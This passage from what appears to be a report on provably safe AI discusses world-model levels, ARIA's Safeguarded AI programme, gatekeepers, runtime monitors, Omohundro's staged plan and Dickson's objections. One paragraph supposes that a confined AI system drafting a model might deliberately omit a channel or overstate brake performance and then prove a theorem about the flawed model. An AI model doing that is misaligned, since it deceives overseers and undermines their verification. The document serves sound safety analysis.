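Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models on a scale from 0 to 5. Level 1 is a trained simulator that nobody can inspect, level 3 is a set of causal models that human experts have fully audited, and level 4 is a model proved to be a sound simplification of the laws of physics. Level 5 needs no model, because the specification holds in every possible world. The toy machine's proofs likewise hold for every possible program. A builder can mix levels, for example by using weaker models for people than for sensors.

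They also rank specifications from level 0, where there is none, to level 7, a complete account of everything humans want. Hand-written rules for limited properties, like Omohundro's four constraints and the vehicle's *d* ≥ 0, are at level 3.

People are the hardest part to model. An accurate predictor of human behaviour would itself be an AGI, as Dalrymple and colleagues note, and probably not one that anybody could understand. They propose listing the things a person might do and requiring the proof to cover all of them. The table row with the approaching person does this for walking speed. This works when the list is short and the constraint is about distance. If the constraint is about persuasion or financial loss, listing everything people might do will probably make the theorem unprovable, as it did in traffic.

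Proponents of such proofs answer the objection that the world is too complex to model by arguing that an AI system could be very dangerous only if it could reliably carry out complicated plans, and that sufficiently accurate models must then be possible. This argument is weaker than it looks because a guarantee requires a model that is right about every plan that might work, and an attacker needs to be right about only one. A learned model could also be accurate enough for the AI system to use but impossible for people to audit. Their better reply is that every way of making AI safe relies on assumptions about the world, and building a world model at least involves writing them down.

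### How ARIA's programme changed

Dalrymple was then at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public body that funds ambitious research. ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme, which began in 2024, was the largest attempt covered in this report to put such a framework into practice. Its first thesis, a document setting out the programme's aims, appeared early that year. The programme aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a verified "gatekeeper".

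In the second thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann gives two reasons for a change of plan. First, AI had advanced faster than the programme expected, so ARIA cancelled the part that would have trained its own models and moved the £18 million to tools for formal modelling and proof. Second, timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, so the programme turned to making society more resilient.

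The first use of the tools is now cybersecurity, with energy grids, transport and medical devices to follow as the tools mature. For these later uses, Ammann describes a main controller, a runtime monitor and a backup controller, with a proof about all three together. ModelPlex and VeriPhy use the same arrangement. The programme ends in late 2027, and Ammann leaves open how fast it can move beyond software.

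The new plan requires less cooperation. A gatekeeper protects people only if the developers of powerful systems agree to use one, whereas the owner of a power station can install verified software without anyone else's consent. But the software protects the power station from attack without constraining the AI system that attacks it, so ARIA has moved some way from Omohundro's original aim in 2013.

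### What each stage must hand to the next

In Omohundro's staged plan, the early systems help to model human values and forms of government, and to prove that their less constrained successors are safe. The finished infrastructure would also have to detect dangerous systems, preferably before anyone deploys them. He saw that this might require pervasive surveillance, and hoped that intelligent systems could watch for precisely specified behaviour while provably keeping everything else private.

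Suppose the first stage is a confined program that finds proofs, the second drives a cart around a fenced yard, and the third drives among people. Before the cart moves, the first stage and its operators have to supply several things:

| What the cart needs | Who or what can check it |
|---|---|
| a driving program or guard, with its proof | the proof checker |
| a formal model of the cart and the yard | people with measuring instruments |
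| a constraint that makes sense in the yard | people |
| a fallback that is safe in the yard | the proof checker, if the model is right |

Each move to a freer environment may remove the safe fallback action that the previous proof relied on, and this is easy to overlook. For example, a flying machine that switches off its motors will fall.

The earlier theorem does not apply here because its induction over self-modified versions kept the constraint and the model fixed, whereas both now change at every stage. Each new model therefore needs its own evidence.

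Runtime monitors can supply some of that evidence. Mitsch and Platzer treat frequent alarms as a sign that the model needs revision. Conversely, if the cart brakes 3,000 times without departing from its model, and the trials are independent, its builders can be 95% confident that it departs less than about once in every 1,000 times it brakes. But those trials cover only a dry yard, and the third stage needs figures for wet streets. The cart can't collect these without leaving the yard, so people will have to measure them or accept a weaker guarantee for a while.

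If the confined system drafts the model, it can leave out a channel or overstate how well the brakes work, by mistake or on purpose, and then prove a correct theorem about the flawed model. People can audit a page of equations about a cart much more easily than a model of human values, which is one of the first things Omohundro wanted from early systems. A proof checker can't judge a model of human values either, so building one seems badly suited to the confined stage and should be left until later, or to people.

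### Dickson's objections and Omohundro's replies

In 2024 Andrew Dickson criticised Tegmark and Omohundro's hopes for proofs about the physical world, and Omohundro replied. Dickson argued that biology and society have no formal models good enough for proofs, that nobody can measure the initial conditions such a proof would need, and that strong guarantees are a long way off.

On the first point, Omohundro replied that physicists already have complete laws for everything in ordinary human experience, and that engineers have precise models of fluids, elastic materials and much else, some of which researchers are now translating into Lean. Even if the laws are complete, they don't by themselves provide a usable model. For example, nobody can compute from particle physics whether a new molecule will poison someone. Dalrymple and colleagues, including Omohundro, concede that even a perfect theory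 of physics would not be enough to predict this, because toxicity also depends on the state of human cells.

Conceding this also means accepting much of the second objection. They propose inferring the unknown state from data and treating the remaining uncertainty cautiously. This is reasonable, but it produces a statistical estimate, and a theorem that starts from an estimate cannot be more certain than the estimate.

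Omohundro's better reply is that builders can design systems so that their safety is provable. For the vehicle, they can fit stronger brakes, lower the top speed or put up a fence. But they can't redesign the human body or all the software that other people run. Another participant in the exchange described a program that triggers an unknown bug in a remote database server by sending it a series of innocent-looking requests. To rule this out, the program's builders would need the same models of remote services as for the earlier agent with network access.

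On the third point, Omohundro cited experts who expected AI systems to prove theorems as well as people with doctorates by 2026. That forecast looks much better now than it might have in 2024, because an AI agent has since written the verified compiler. But proofs were never the only obstacle for physical systems, since the vehicle still hits the wall because of one wrong number, even though its proof takes only a paragraph.

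The three objections have little force in the restricted case. The initial condition of a confined computer is the content of its memory, which measured start-up can confirm exactly. Biology and society matter only through the people who read the output or hold the keys. Strong guarantees for small programs already exist. The vehicle in front of the wall is an intermediate case, because its proof needs only a few measured quantities, and engineers can bound the error in each. The objections apply fully to DNA synthesisers, open networks and the last stages of Omohundro's plan.

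Another reader asked Omohundro whether he could prove that a system like the human brain would always act safely. Omohundro said he was concentrating on infrastructure that can withstand attacks by AI. He meant software without security holes, cryptography that resists mathematical attack and hardware that leaks no signals, none of which requires a model of biology. But he also included social mechanisms that resist manipulation, and proving that they do would require the formal model of society that Dickson says does not exist.
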